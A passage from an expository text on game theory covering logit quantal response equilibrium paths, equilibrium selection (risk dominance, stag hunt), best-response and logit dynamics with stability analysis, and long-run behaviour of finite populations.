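When β = 1 and J = 1.5, three equilibria exist for h between −0.208 and 0.208. If h starts well below zero and rises slowly, a low-activation equilibrium persists until h reaches 0.208, when 21 percent activate. For any higher h, the only equilibrium has at least 96 percent activating. When h falls again, the high-activation equilibrium persists until h reaches −0.208. Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues, in *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, call this hysteresis and suggest it as one reason groups are often slow to respond to threats or opportunities.

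### The path that starts at an even split

The principal branch is the continuous path of logit equilibria that starts from one half at λ = 0. In the coordination game it ends at the action with the higher payoff against an even split, which follows in a few lines from the formula for λ.

Suppose γ > 1, so that not activating is better when half the population activates. For every x below one half, ln(x/(1 − x)) and g(x) are both negative, so their ratio λ is positive. It is zero at x = 1/2, varies continuously, and grows without bound as x approaches 0, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity while the gap stays near −γ. The equilibria between 0 and 1/2 therefore form one continuous curve that contains each share exactly once and runs from one half at λ = 0 to nobody activating as λ goes to infinity. If γ < 1, the same argument for x above one half gives a curve that leads to everybody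 activating. If γ = 1, one half is an equilibrium at every λ, and the path splits at λ = 2, where nothing favors either branch.

In their theory of how to choose among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the action that is better against an even split risk-dominant. This need not be the action that makes everyone best off. Suppose two people who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare is worth 3 whatever anyone else does. If a share x of people hunt stag, the payoff gap in favour of stag is 4x − 3. This is −1 at an even split, so the principal branch approaches everyone hunting hares as λ grows without bound. Logit equilibria in which most people hunt stag also exist once λ passes 3.59, but they lie on a curve that never meets the principal branch.

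The argument works for any continuous payoff gap. The path starts at one half, moves towards the action that is better there, and ends at the first Nash equilibrium it reaches. In the entry game, entering is better at an even split, so the path rises to 0.7.

### Starting somewhere else

An even split is the starting point only because the plain logit rule treats the two actions alike. With a default weight p on activating, the equilibrium condition becomes

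λ = [ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / g(x),

and the path starts at x = p. The same proof applies with p in place of one half, so the sign of g(p) decides where the path ends. For γ = 2 the threshold is 2/3. With p = 0.6 the path ends with nobody activating, and with p = 0.7 it ends with everybody activating. At λ = 100 a default weight of 0.7 works like a bonus of less than 0.01 for activating, which hardly affects anyone's choice away from a tie, yet it has settled which of the two outcomes the path reaches.

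The modeller can change the starting point without meaning to. Suppose γ = 1.5, so the threshold is 0.6. If the model lists two identical versions of activating as separate actions, two thirds of the population activates under random choice. That share is above the threshold, so the path ends at 1 instead of 0. Skewed noise also moves the starting point. In a game with a threshold of 0.45, the path ends at 0 with the one-sided Gumbel shock that made agents activate only 43 percent of the time at a tie, while the ordinary logit path ends at 1.

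λ falls along part of some paths. With γ = 0.2 and p = 0.2, λ rises to 3.504 as the share grows from 0.2 to 0.39, falls to 3.445 as the share grows to 0.59, and rises from then on. To follow this path to full rationality, a population would have to become slightly less rational for part of the way. If λ only rose, the share would have to jump from 0.39 to about 0.72 when λ passed 3.504.

### More actions and more than one population

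McKelvey and Palfrey proved that almost every finite game has a single path from uniform random choice to one Nash equilibrium. "Almost every" means that payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing an exception. The coordination game with γ = 1 is an exception.

The idea of the proof is that, except in special games, the logit equilibria at all values of λ form smooth curves that never cross and never stop at a finite λ. Only one equilibrium exists at λ = 0, so the curve that starts there cannot return to λ = 0 and must continue as λ goes to infinity, where its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, extends the result to other smooth response rules that favour better actions and abandon worse ones as noise vanishes.

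Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, argued that in games with two players and two actions each, the path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that this can fail when the players have different payoffs. The path's endpoint is harder to describe in larger games.

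Suppose buyers and sellers each choose standard A or B, and both get zero if they mismatch. Under A a seller gets 20 and a buyer 1; under B a seller gets 10 and a buyer 3. Hofbauer explains that in games like this the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of payoffs. Here that is B, with 30 against 20, but the logit path ends at A. Sellers have much more at stake, so at λ = 0.3 they already choose A 86 percent of the time, which is enough to make A the better choice for buyers. Dividing the sellers' payoffs by ten leaves the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium unchanged, but the path then ends at B. Zhang and Hofbauer find that when the noise comes from the logarithmic cost, the path ends at the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. In this example, that rule also selects A with the original payoffs and B with the rescaled ones.

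In games with three actions, a dominated action can determine which equilibrium the path reaches. Zhang starts with a symmetric game in which the first action earns 5 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second earns 1 against the first and 4 against itself. Against an even split, the first action earns 3.5 and the second 2.5, so the path ends at the first. Zhang then adds a third action that earns 0 against the first, 2 against the second and 6 against itself. Against the third action, the first earns 0 and the second earns 7. The third action is always worse than the second, but at low λ many people use it, and the second does very well against them, so the path now ends at the second. Zhang proves that for any strict symmetric equilibrium of a two-player symmetric game, adding one suitable dominated action makes the path end at that equilibrium.

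### Following the path by computer

The path leads to a Nash equilibrium, so one can compute an equilibrium by tracing it. Turocy showed how to do this reliably, and Gambit, a free software package for game theory, uses his method. The program starts at λ = 0, where choice is uniformly random. At each step it predicts the next point from the direction of the curve, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation.

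Gambit measures each step by its length along the curve rather than by the increase in λ, because equal steps in λ could skip a long stretch where behaviour changes quickly and could not follow a path that doubles back. By default, the program stops when no player could gain more than one hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by switching strategies.

In games where players move in turn, a strategy has to specify a choice for every situation that might arise, so a player with ten separate decisions between two options has 1,024 strategies. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, works instead with sequences of actions, of which that player has only 21, and proves that the resulting equilibria exactly match the logit equilibria of the full game. The path of equilibria that Hou follows can start from any mixture that gives every strategy a positive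 probability, and choosing that mixture amounts to choosing default weights. In trials on three small games, the path reached a Nash equilibrium from random starting points. The method makes the path easier to compute, but a user who wants a particular equilibrium still has to justify the starting point.

### Limits that are not trembling-hand perfect

Selten proposed in 1975 that a reasonable equilibrium should survive small mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of situations in which everyone uses every action with at least some tiny probability and otherwise maximises exactly. A limit logit equilibrium need not be trembling-hand perfect, even though logit players' mistakes also vanish in the limit. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper gives an example in a game with three actions.

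Actions 1 and 3 pay 1 against each other and against themselves, and action 2 always pays nothing. Against action 2, action 3 pays a positive amount A and action 1 pays nothing, so action 3 is never worse than action 1 and sometimes better. An exact maximiser chooses action 3 if there is any chance of meeting action 2, and everyone choosing action 3 is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

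With A = 5, logit players at λ = 2 choose action 3 about 60 percent of the time and action 1 about 35 percent. At λ = 5 the shares are 52 and 48 percent, and at λ = 10 they are almost exactly equal. The share of players who choose action 2 by mistake shrinks roughly like exp(−λ)/2, which is faster than their sensitivity λ grows. So λ times the advantage of action 3 goes to zero, and the limit is an even split between actions 1 and 3. With a larger A the limit is the same, but λ must be higher before the split is nearly even.

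One of Selten's examples shows the same effect in a game where players move in turn. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives payoffs of (1, 1), with player 1's payoff listed first. Otherwise player 2 can stop, which gives (0, 2), or pass the move back. Player 1 then chooses between (0, 3) and (2, 0). Player 1 would choose (2, 0), so player 2 should stop.

Gambit's manual traces the logit path for this game, with complete plans as the actions. At a λ of about one million, player 1 stops immediately in almost every play, while player 2 is still about equally likely to plan to stop or pass. Player 2 moves only about twice in a hundred billion plays, so player 2's plan makes almost no difference to the payoff.

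The result changes if players make a separate logit choice at each move, based on payoffs once the game has reached that move. Player 2 then compares a payoff of 2 with one of almost 0 and stops. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this version in 1998, and Gambit uses it by default for games in which players move in turn. Hou cites a 2024 variant by Cao, Chen and Dang that instead changes the path itself and does lead to a perfect equilibrium.

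### Is the end of the path a prediction?

Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, distinguishes the end of the principal branch from limits of logit equilibria in general. In a finite game any strict equilibrium is such a limit, so people's initial beliefs are crucial. On this view the principal branch is a good way to compute an equilibrium, but it predicts behaviour only if people start from an even split and move along the path, and the logit rule implies neither condition.

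The usual defence is that λ rises with experience. People know little about the payoffs of a new game, so they choose almost at random at first and more precisely as they learn. Zhang points out that estimates of λ usually do increase over the course of an experiment. The path therefore roughly describes how play changes in a group that learns slowly enough to stay near equilibrium. We can infer little from it about a group that begins with a shared habit, because that group starts somewhere else. A path that doubles back cannot describe this kind of learning, because λ falls along part of it.

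A second defence answers the complaint that the logit form is arbitrary. With two actions and one population, any noise that gives even odds at a tie starts the path at one half and ends it at the same equilibrium as logit noise does. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) prove a similar result for two players in different roles, under certain conditions on the payoffs, for any noise that is symmetric across players and actions. The sensitivity to dominated actions may not be a flaw either. Zhang cites a 1990 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which such actions influenced which equilibrium people reached.

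Logit equilibrium fits some coordination experiments better than others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort level from 1 to 7, with payoffs that depended on the lowest effort in the group. When extra effort was costly, every group drifted towards an inefficient equilibrium. When it cost nothing, 96 percent of people chose the highest level by the last round. Yi reports that logit equilibria come close to the final rounds of both treatments. In later experiments, payoffs depended on the median effort of nine people, and each group settled at its initial median. The only limit in Yi's model of that game is the highest effort, which most groups did not reach. Yi suspects that part of the mismatch comes from treating effort as continuous when the players had only seven levels.

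Another coordination experiment, *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, used a two-action game in which one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and better for everyone, but only half the subjects chose its action. In a symmetric game, the principal branch includes an even split only when λ is near zero.

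## Adjustment over time near the threshold

Whether a population reaches a logit equilibrium, and returns to it after a disturbance, depends on how people revise their choices. In the entry game, it depends heavily on whether they revise a few at a time or all at once.

### A few revisions at a time

Hofbauer and Sandholm give each of N agents a clock that rings at random moments, on average once per unit of time. An agent keeps the same action until the clock rings, then looks at the current payoffs and chooses again. Let P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−λg(x))) be the logit probability of activating when the share is x.

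With probability 1 − x, the next agent to revise is not activating. That agent switches with probability P(x), which raises the share by 1/N. With probability x, the agent is activating and switches away with probability 1 − P(x), which lowers the share by 1/N. The expected change is therefore

[(1 − x)P(x) − x(1 − P(x))] / N = (P(x) − x) / N.

About N clocks ring per unit of time, so the share moves at the rate

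dx/dt = P(x) − x.

This is the logit dynamic, which Osawa credits to a 1998 book by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Its resting points are the logit equilibria. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have entered the market in the entry game and λ = 10, so that P is 0.73. In one unit of time, about 292 of the 400 people outside enter and about 161 of the 600 inside leave, so the share in the market rises at a rate of 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.13. The actual path is random, but Hofbauer and Sandholm show that over any fixed stretch of time a large enough population stays close to the solution of this equation.

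The version for exact maximisers is older. Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, wanted a theory in which people need to know no more about a game than shoppers know about an economy, where it is enough to respond to prices. In their model, only a small portion of people notice the current pattern of behaviour in any short interval. Those people switch to a best response, without anticipating what others will do next. With the best-response correspondence B in place of P, the motion becomes

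dx/dt ∈ B(x) − x,

which is the best-response dynamic.

### Why the limit is a set of directions

The symbol ∈ replaces the equals sign because B(x) is a set. If activating has the higher payoff, everyone who revises activates and the share rises at the rate 1 − x. If it has the lower payoff, the share falls at the rate x. At a threshold x̂, any proportion of the revisers may activate, so the rate can be anything from −x̂ to 1 − x̂. This rule is a differential inclusion, which gives a set of allowed rates at each point instead of the single rate given by an ordinary differential equation.

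Assigning a single value at the threshold can leave the equation without a solution. In the entry game, the velocity is close to 0.3 just below the threshold of 0.7 and close to −0.7 just above it. Under the one-half convention, the velocity at the threshold is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. A population that starts with an empty market climbs to 0.7, and the equation has no solution after that moment. The population cannot stay at 0.7 because the velocity there is −0.2, cannot fall because the velocity just below is positive, and cannot rise because the velocity just above is negative.

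The inclusion has a rest point at the threshold, because the velocities allowed there range from −0.7 to 0.3 and so include zero. A solution is a continuous path, possibly with corners, whose velocity is in the allowed set at almost every moment. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) notes that every starting point has at least one solution and may have more.

### The entry game stops at its threshold

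Below 0.7, the share still outside the market shrinks exponentially, so

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x(0)) exp(−t).

Starting from an empty market, the share in the market reaches 0.7 at t = ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20. Above 0.7, the share shrinks exponentially, so a full market falls to the threshold at t = ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36. The population then stays there, because any move away would immediately reverse. The solution is unique from every starting point and reaches the equilibrium in finite time.

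No tie-breaking convention can change this path. At a tie, always entering would give a velocity of 0.3, never entering −0.7 and tossing a coin −0.2, and all three are already in the allowed set. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) make the same point in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* about populations whose members have different thresholds. Their agents choose the first option at a tie, but the same inclusion describes large populations that choose the other option or pick at random.

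Vyas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-type random game dynamics*, study a setting where it is easy to see why the tie-breaking convention has no lasting effect. Their agents arrive one after another. Each sees what share of earlier arrivals chose each action, then makes one permanent choice. Ties go to the lowest-numbered action.

Suppose the entry game works this way and entering has the lower number. The first person enters, the second stays out because the market looks full, and so on. After ten arrivals, seven have entered and the eleventh faces an exact tie. Under the tie rule the eleventh enters, which raises the share to 8/11, so the twelfth stays out. Under the opposite rule the eleventh would stay out, the share would fall to 7/11, and the twelfth would enter. Either way, 8 of the first 12 have entered. The same thing happens at every later tie, so the rule only affects which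 of two consecutive arrivals enters.

Vyas and colleagues prove that with two actions the share almost surely settles at a single point. That point can be a threshold at which the lowest-number rule has no equilibrium, as in this example. They replace the discontinuous equation with a differential inclusion that contains the velocities on both sides of the threshold and every velocity between them.

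### The coordination game can leave at any time

In the coordination game, the share of the population that activates moves away from the threshold on both sides. With two equally good standards, a starting share of 0.499 falls until nobody activates, while a starting share of 0.501 rises until everybody does.

From exactly x̂, the inclusion has infinitely many solutions. The population may stay at x̂ for ever. It may also stay until some time T, which can be zero or any positive number, and then rise along

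x(t) = 1 − (1 − x̂) exp(−(t − T)),

or fall along x̂ exp(−(t − T)). Each of these paths obeys the inclusion, because a velocity of zero is allowed at the tie and the velocity after departure is the only one allowed on that side. Once it has left, the population cannot come back.

Gilboa and Matsui built their theory around this weakness of mixed equilibria. A population at x̂ can drift away while everyone keeps choosing optimally. Gilboa and Matsui also assume that people cannot observe the state exactly, so a reviser may respond to any state very close to the true one. They call an equilibrium socially stable if a population that starts there cannot reach any other state as these errors shrink toward zero. In the coordination game, the two extremes are socially stable and x̂ is not. In the entry game, 0.7 is socially stable even though everyone there is indifferent.

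The logit dynamic has only one solution from each starting point, so as λ grows it approaches just one of the many paths from x̂. Take γ = 2, where x̂ = 2/3. At the tie, logit agents activate with probability one half, below the current share of 2/3, so the share starts to fall. Not activating then has the higher payoff, and the share falls faster. At large λ this takes almost no time, and the path approaches the solution that leaves x̂ downwards at once. With a default weight of 0.7 on activating, the share would rise instead. The probability at a tie therefore determines which extreme the population reaches, but only if it starts at exactly x̂. In the entry game, that probability doesn't affect the path.

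One population can have both kinds of tie. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use the example of a new vaccine that some people want while coverage is low and others want only once coverage is high. In one of their cases, 60 percent of people take the first option if at most 85 percent of the population does. Another 30 percent take it if at least 75 percent do, and the remaining 10 percent take it if at least 35 percent do.

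There are three equilibria. At a share of 0.70, nobody is indifferent. At 0.75, the middle group is indifferent and the equilibrium is unstable. At 0.85, the crowd-avoiders are indifferent and the equilibrium is stable. If the share starts at 0.74, it falls to 0.70, and if it starts at 0.76, it rises to 0.85, which it reaches after 0.47 units of time. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that every equilibrium where crowd-avoiders are indifferent is stable, that every equilibrium where crowd-followers are indifferent is unstable, and that the population always converges to an equilibrium.

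### How stability depends on λ

At finite λ, a single number measures stability. Near a logit equilibrium x, the velocity P(x) − x is roughly proportional to the distance from equilibrium, and its slope is P′(x) − 1. The slope of the logit curve is λg′(x)P(1 − P), and at an equilibrium P equals x. So a small disturbance grows or shrinks at the rate

−1 + λg′(x)x(1 − x).

If this number is negative the disturbance dies out, and if it is positive the population moves away.

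| Game | λ | Logit equilibrium | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 | 0.540 | −1.25 |
| Entry | 10 | 0.642 | −3.30 |
| Entry | 100 | 0.692 | −22.3 |
| Coordination, γ = 2 | 5 | 0.00005 | −1.00 |
| Coordination, γ = 2 | 5 | 0.735 | +1.93 |
| Coordination, γ = 2 | 5 | 0.993 | −0.89 |

The gap in the entry game has slope −1, so both terms are negative and the equilibrium is stable at every λ. As λ grows, the rate becomes more negative without limit, roughly as −0.21λ. At λ = 100, half of any small disturbance is gone after 0.03 units of time. Because the rate grows in this way, the population reaches equilibrium in finite time in the limit, although at any finite λ it only approaches it.

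The slope is positive in the coordination game. Near the threshold, x(1 − x) stays close to x̂(1 − x̂), so the rate grows with λ and eventually becomes positive. Near the extremes, x(1 − x) shrinks exponentially, faster than λ grows, so the rate tends to −1. For γ = 1, the rate at x = 1/2 is −1 + λ/2, which changes sign at λ = 2, where the single equilibrium splits into three.

Differentiating the condition λ = ln(x/(1 − x))/g(x) shows that an equilibrium is stable exactly when a small increase in λ would raise the share taking the better action. Every equilibrium is therefore unstable on the stretch where the path with γ = 0.2 and a default weight of 0.2 doubles back. A population could not follow the path there even if its λ fell at just the right pace, because any disturbance would push it away from the path.

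### General results, and games that cycle

Cianfanelli and Como prove two results that hold in every population game. Each strict Nash equilibrium has a curve of stable logit equilibria that approaches it as λ grows. When λ is small enough, a single equilibrium attracts the population from every starting point. The second result holds because people who choose almost at random barely react to what others do, so any two paths draw together. With two actions, a single attracting equilibrium is guaranteed if λ times the steepest slope of the gap is below 4. For the coordination game with γ = 1, this condition gives λ < 2, which is the exact bound. For γ = 2 it gives λ < 1.33, although the extra equilibria appear only at 3.11.

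Between these extremes, convergence depends on the structure of the game. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove convergence for three classes of games, under logit and other kinds of payoff noise.

In stable games, switching to an action makes it less attractive relative to the action people left. With two actions, this means the gap never rises with x, as in the entry game. There is then only one equilibrium at each λ, and every path leads to it. The proof uses a hypothetical problem in which the population jointly picks the shares that maximise payoff minus the cost of control, with payoffs held at their current values. The difference between that maximum and the value achieved by the current shares shrinks along every path.

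Potential games include the routing games and every two-action game with one population, where the area under g serves as the potential. Under the logit dynamic, the quantity that always rises is

potential + entropy/λ.

Its slope is g(x) − ln(x/(1 − x))/λ, which is positive exactly when P(x) is larger than x. In the entry game this function has one peak. In the coordination game with γ = 1, it has one peak, at one half, for λ up to 2. For larger λ it has two peaks, and the unstable equilibrium is at the bottom of the valley between them.

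The third class, supermodular games, generalises coordination games. Actions are ordered, and moving up the order becomes more attractive when others do so. Paths from almost every starting point converge to an equilibrium. This result requires the noise to come from random shocks to payoffs, because some control costs have side effects on other actions that would upset the ordering used in the proof.

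Cianfanelli and Como add a class of games that these results do not cover, called monotone separable games. In these games, an action combines separate choices, and each choice becomes less attractive as more people make it. One example is the journey over two pairs of roads, with drivers who differ in how much they mind congestion. Such games generally have no potential, but they have a single equilibrium at every λ, and all paths converge to it.

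A single population with two actions cannot cycle under the logit dynamic, because the share playing each action moves along a line and the dynamic allows only one direction at each point. A population with three actions can cycle. Cianfanelli and Como simulate a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 2 for a match. The population settles on equal shares at λ = 1 and can cycle indefinitely at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it settles on one of the three actions, and which one depends on where it starts. The formula for the rate extends to this case and implies that equal shares lose their stability at λ = 1.5.

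Exact maximisers can also cycle. Vyas and colleagues describe a venue with a free queue, a moderately priced queue and an expensive queue with no wait. If some customers have cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, the share of customers in each queue may never settle. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* constructs games with a single Nash equilibrium in which the best-response dynamic eliminates every action the equilibrium uses, from almost every starting point.

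### Everyone revising at once

Everything so far assumes that people revise at different moments. Suppose instead that the whole population chooses once a day, knowing only yesterday's share. Then tomorrow's share is simply P(x), and a small disturbance is multiplied each day by the slope of the logit curve,

λg′(x)x(1 − x).

The equilibrium is stable if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. In the coordination game it is positive, so the stability condition is the same as before. In the entry game it is negative, and the share entering overshoots the equilibrium if players respond too strongly. The multiplier reaches −1 at λ = 4.17, where 60.1 percent enter. For larger λ the market alternates between crowded and uncrowded days. At λ = 5 the share entering settles into a cycle between 28 and 89 percent, and at λ = 10 it alternates between 5 and 99.9 percent.

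The pure threshold rule is worse because everyone enters if yesterday's share was below 0.7 and nobody enters if it was above 0.7, so the market alternates between full and empty forever. Starting at exactly 0.7 does not prevent this under the one-half convention, because half the people enter the next day, everyone enters the day after, and then nobody does.

Now let only a fraction α of people revise each day. Tomorrow's share is (1 − α)x + αP(x), and the entry game's equilibrium is stable if

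α(1 + λx(1 − x)) < 2.

| Fraction revising each day | Highest stable λ | Share entering at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.17 | 0.601 |
| One half | 13.2 | 0.652 |
| One tenth | 89 | 0.691 |
| One hundredth | 946 | 0.699 |

Under the pure threshold rule, the share never settles completely. If a fraction α = 0.1 of people revise each day, the share soon enters the range from 0.63 to 0.73 and stays there. In general the range has width α, so as α falls to zero the path approaches the one that reaches 0.7 and stops.

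When a fixed fraction α of the population revises each day, the population starts to oscillate once λ is large enough, but at any fixed λ the oscillation disappears once α is small enough. The continuous-time dynamic takes α to zero first, so the entry game is stable under it at every λ. In the epidemic model too, λ determines which equilibria are stable.

### Accuracy that rises only while play is stable

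People can learn which action pays more only if payoffs stay steady long enough to compare them, which they do not in a market that swings between full and empty. The usual assumption that λ rises with experience can therefore fail. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte 2023) makes λ depend on whether play settles. The process starts at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random. Everyone then revises at once, repeatedly, until play settles. If the resulting equilibrium is stable, λ goes up by a small step and the population adjusts again. If play stops settling, λ stops rising. This process gives each game its own λ, so a researcher does not have to fit one to the data.

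In the entry game, λ would stop at 4.17, with 60 percent of people entering. People would never become accurate enough for the share to reach 0.7. Compte shows that in games with no equilibrium in pure strategies, λ nearly always stops at some finite value, because at high λ the equilibrium is unstable when everyone revises at once.

A barrier can also keep people from a pure equilibrium that would be stable if they reached it. Compte gives an example with four actions. Three beat one another in a cycle, and the fourth has a payoff of 1 against itself. Everyone choosing the fourth is the only pure Nash equilibrium. Let θ be the first action's payoff against the fourth. If θ = 0.49, λ rises without limit and everyone ends up choosing the fourth action. If θ = 0.5, λ stops at 3.02, and only 43 percent choose it. If θ = 0.9, λ stops at 2.42, although play would be stable again at any λ above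 29. A population that already had such a high λ could stay at the equilibrium, but one whose λ rises gradually never gets past the unstable range.

The centipede game has an even wider barrier. In Compte's version, two players each choose an exit time from 1 to 100. The pot grows with time, and whoever leaves first gets 70 percent of it. Each wants to leave just before the other, so exits become earlier until the chance of meeting someone patient makes a late exit attractive again. At λ = 0.5, the best exit time goes from 58 to 52, 45, 39, 34, 29 and 25, then jumps back to 58. λ stops rising at 0.3, where the most common exit time is 42, and play does not become stable again until λ is about 30. In the two centipede experiments that Compte models, people left earlier than this process predicts.

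Gradual revision removes a limit on λ that comes from overshooting, but not one that comes from a cycle of best responses. In the entry game, the limit exists only because everyone revises at once. It rises from 4.17 to 89 if a tenth of people revise each day, and it disappears in continuous time. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the limit and bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, however, equal shares become unstable at λ = 1.13 when everyone revises at once and still become unstable at λ = 1.5 when people revise one by one.

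The predicted behaviour does not depend on the units of payoff. If every payoff in the entry game were ten times larger, λ would stop at 0.417 instead of 4.17, and 60 percent would still enter. If λ were fixed, higher stakes would make choices more accurate, but Compte cites experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in which scaling up the payoffs did not have that effect.

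## Finite populations and the order of limits

The logit dynamic describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a town of a thousand people, some randomness remains. Every logit chooser sometimes takes the worse action, and a long enough run of these mistakes will eventually carry the town away from any equilibrium. Over time, every possible number of activators recurs again and again, so the starting point stops mattering and we can predict the fraction of time the town spends in each state.

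### A formula for the long run

In a population of N people, a randomly chosen person chooses again by the logit rule at each step. If k of the other people activate, this person faces a payoff gap g_k and activates with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−λg_k)).

As in the derivation of the logit dynamic, the number of activators rises from k to k + 1 with probability P(N − k)/N and falls from k + 1 to k with probability (1 − P)(k + 1)/N. P is the same in both expressions because the person who switches sees k others activating either way.

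The population moves one person at a time, so it cannot cross from k to k + 1 twice without crossing back in between. In the long run, crossings in the two directions are equally frequent. The time spent at k + 1, divided by the time spent at k, is therefore

(N − k)/(k + 1) × exp(λg_k).

Multiplying these ratios together, starting from zero activators, gives the time at k as proportional to

C(N, k) × exp(λ(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{k−1})),

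where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. The sum of gaps is N times the potential of the finite game.

Suppose ten people play the entry game, and entering pays 1.2 minus the share of players in the market, including the entrant. Someone who sees k others in the market faces a gap of 0.7 − (k + 1)/10.

| Entrants | Ways to choose them | Sum of gaps | Time at λ = 0 | Time at λ = 10 | Time at λ = 100 |
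|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 1.8 | 20.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 252 | 2.0 | 24.6% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 210 | 2.1 | 20.5% | 46.6% | 63.6% |
| 7 | 120 | 2.1 | 11.7% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 45 | 2.0 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

At λ = 0, payoffs have no effect, and the number of entrants has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. At λ = 100, the process spends almost all its time at the two numbers of entrants with the largest sum of gaps. These sums are equal, so the share of time spent at each number depends only on how many ways there are to choose that many entrants from the ten players.

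### How the count turns into entropy

For large N, the sum of gaps is close to N times U(x), the area under the gap from 0 to the current share x. The logarithm of C(N, k) is close to N times the entropy H(x). The time spent near x is therefore roughly proportional to

exp(λN [U(x) + H(x)/λ]).

Sandholm (2006) derived this separation into a payoff term and an entropy term in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*. The expression in square brackets always rises under the logit dynamic. The dynamic stops at a peak near where it started, but a finite population with large N spends nearly all its time near the highest peak. Entropy is at most about 0.69, so H(x)/λ vanishes as λ grows, and the highest peak of U alone determines the outcome in the limit.

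The λ needed for this can be large. In one of Sandholm's examples, the gap is 81x² − 108x + 203/6, and there are stable equilibria at 50.3 percent activation and at full activation. The potential is 0.0415 higher at full activation. Entropy adds about 0.693/λ to the potential near the even split and almost nothing at full activation, so a large population spends its time near the even split until λ reaches about 16.7. At λ = 16, a player would fail to activate with probability about exp(−109) if everyone else activated, yet the population is almost never in that state.

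Sandholm shows that for every λ, however large, there is a game with a late switch of this kind. But when the two extremes are the only candidates for the long-run outcome, raising λ never moves it from one to the other.

### Coordination in the long run

In the coordination game with random pairing, a person who sees k of the N − 1 others activating faces the gap (1 + γ)k/(N − 1) − γ. Adding these gaps for k from 0 to N − 1 gives N(1 − γ)/2. There is only one way for everybody to activate and one way for nobody to, so the time at the first, divided by the time at the second, is

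exp(λN(1 − γ)/2).

If γ is greater than 1, this ratio goes to zero as λ grows or as N grows. In the long run, the population is almost always at the risk-dominant action, wherever it started. A small difference in quality is enough. With γ = 1.1, 100 people and λ = 5, the ratio is about one in 70 billion. If γ = 1, the population spends equal time at the two extremes.

A state is stochastically stable if the population spends a positive fraction of its time near it in the limit. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, computes an example with 100 hunters. A hare is worth 2 to anyone who hunts it, and a stag is worth 3 to each of two people who hunt it together. The payoff gap in favour of stag is 3x − 2, the same as in the coordination game with γ = 2. At λ = 4, 99 or 100 of the hunters hunt hares virtually all the time, though everyone would be better off if they all hunted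 stags.

The hunters sometimes leave either convention, but they leave the stag convention far more easily. To do so, they must make mistakes until the share hunting stags falls from 1 to 2/3, which lowers the potential by 1/6. To leave the hare convention, they must make mistakes until that share rises from 0 to 2/3, which lowers the potential by 2/3. At large λ, the waiting time to leave the stag convention therefore grows roughly like exp(λN/6), and the waiting time to leave the hare convention grows roughly like exp(2λN/3).

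Blume's 1993 work on logit choice contained the main ideas of this analysis. In the same year, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied people who make mistakes with a fixed small probability. With such mistakes, only their number matters. Among 100 hunters, about 67 must make mistakes to upset the hare convention and about 33 to upset the stag convention, so the hare convention again prevails.

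The usual objection to this approach is the length of these waiting times. At λ = 10, if 100 hunters all start on stags, each would need more than 10⁴⁰ revisions, on average, before the group switched to hares, so the starting point would determine the behavior anyone could observe.

### Ties among whole numbers of people

In a finite population, an exact tie requires the threshold to fall on a whole number of people, which depends on whether people count themselves. If people in the entry game react to the current share in the market without allowing for their own move, 0.7N must be a whole number, so a tie can happen with ten people but not with eleven. If they react to the share among the other N − 1 people, 0.7(N − 1) must be a whole number, so a tie can happen with eleven people but not with ten.

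The next table shows how ten exact maximisers, who revise one at a time, behave in the long run under different conventions for ties. In the middle column, they react to the current total, so all ten are indifferent when seven are in. In the right-hand column, they allow for their own entry, so the only tie is over being the seventh entrant. Outsiders face this tie when six are in, and insiders face it when seven are in.

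| Convention at a tie | React to the current total | Allow for their own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter | 7 in (73% of the time) or 8 (27%) | 7 in |
| Never enter | 6 in (64%) or 7 (36%) | 6 in |
| Toss a coin | 6 in (42%), 7 (48%) or 8 (9%) | 6 in (64%) or 7 (36%) |
| Keep the current action | 7 in | 6 in if they start lower, 7 if they start higher |

The coin toss in the right-hand column gives the same split as the logit rule at λ = 100. In a continuous population, a fixed tie-breaking convention could leave the entry game with no equilibrium. With finitely many people, every convention keeps the market within one person of the threshold, or 0.1 percentage points in a town of 1,000.

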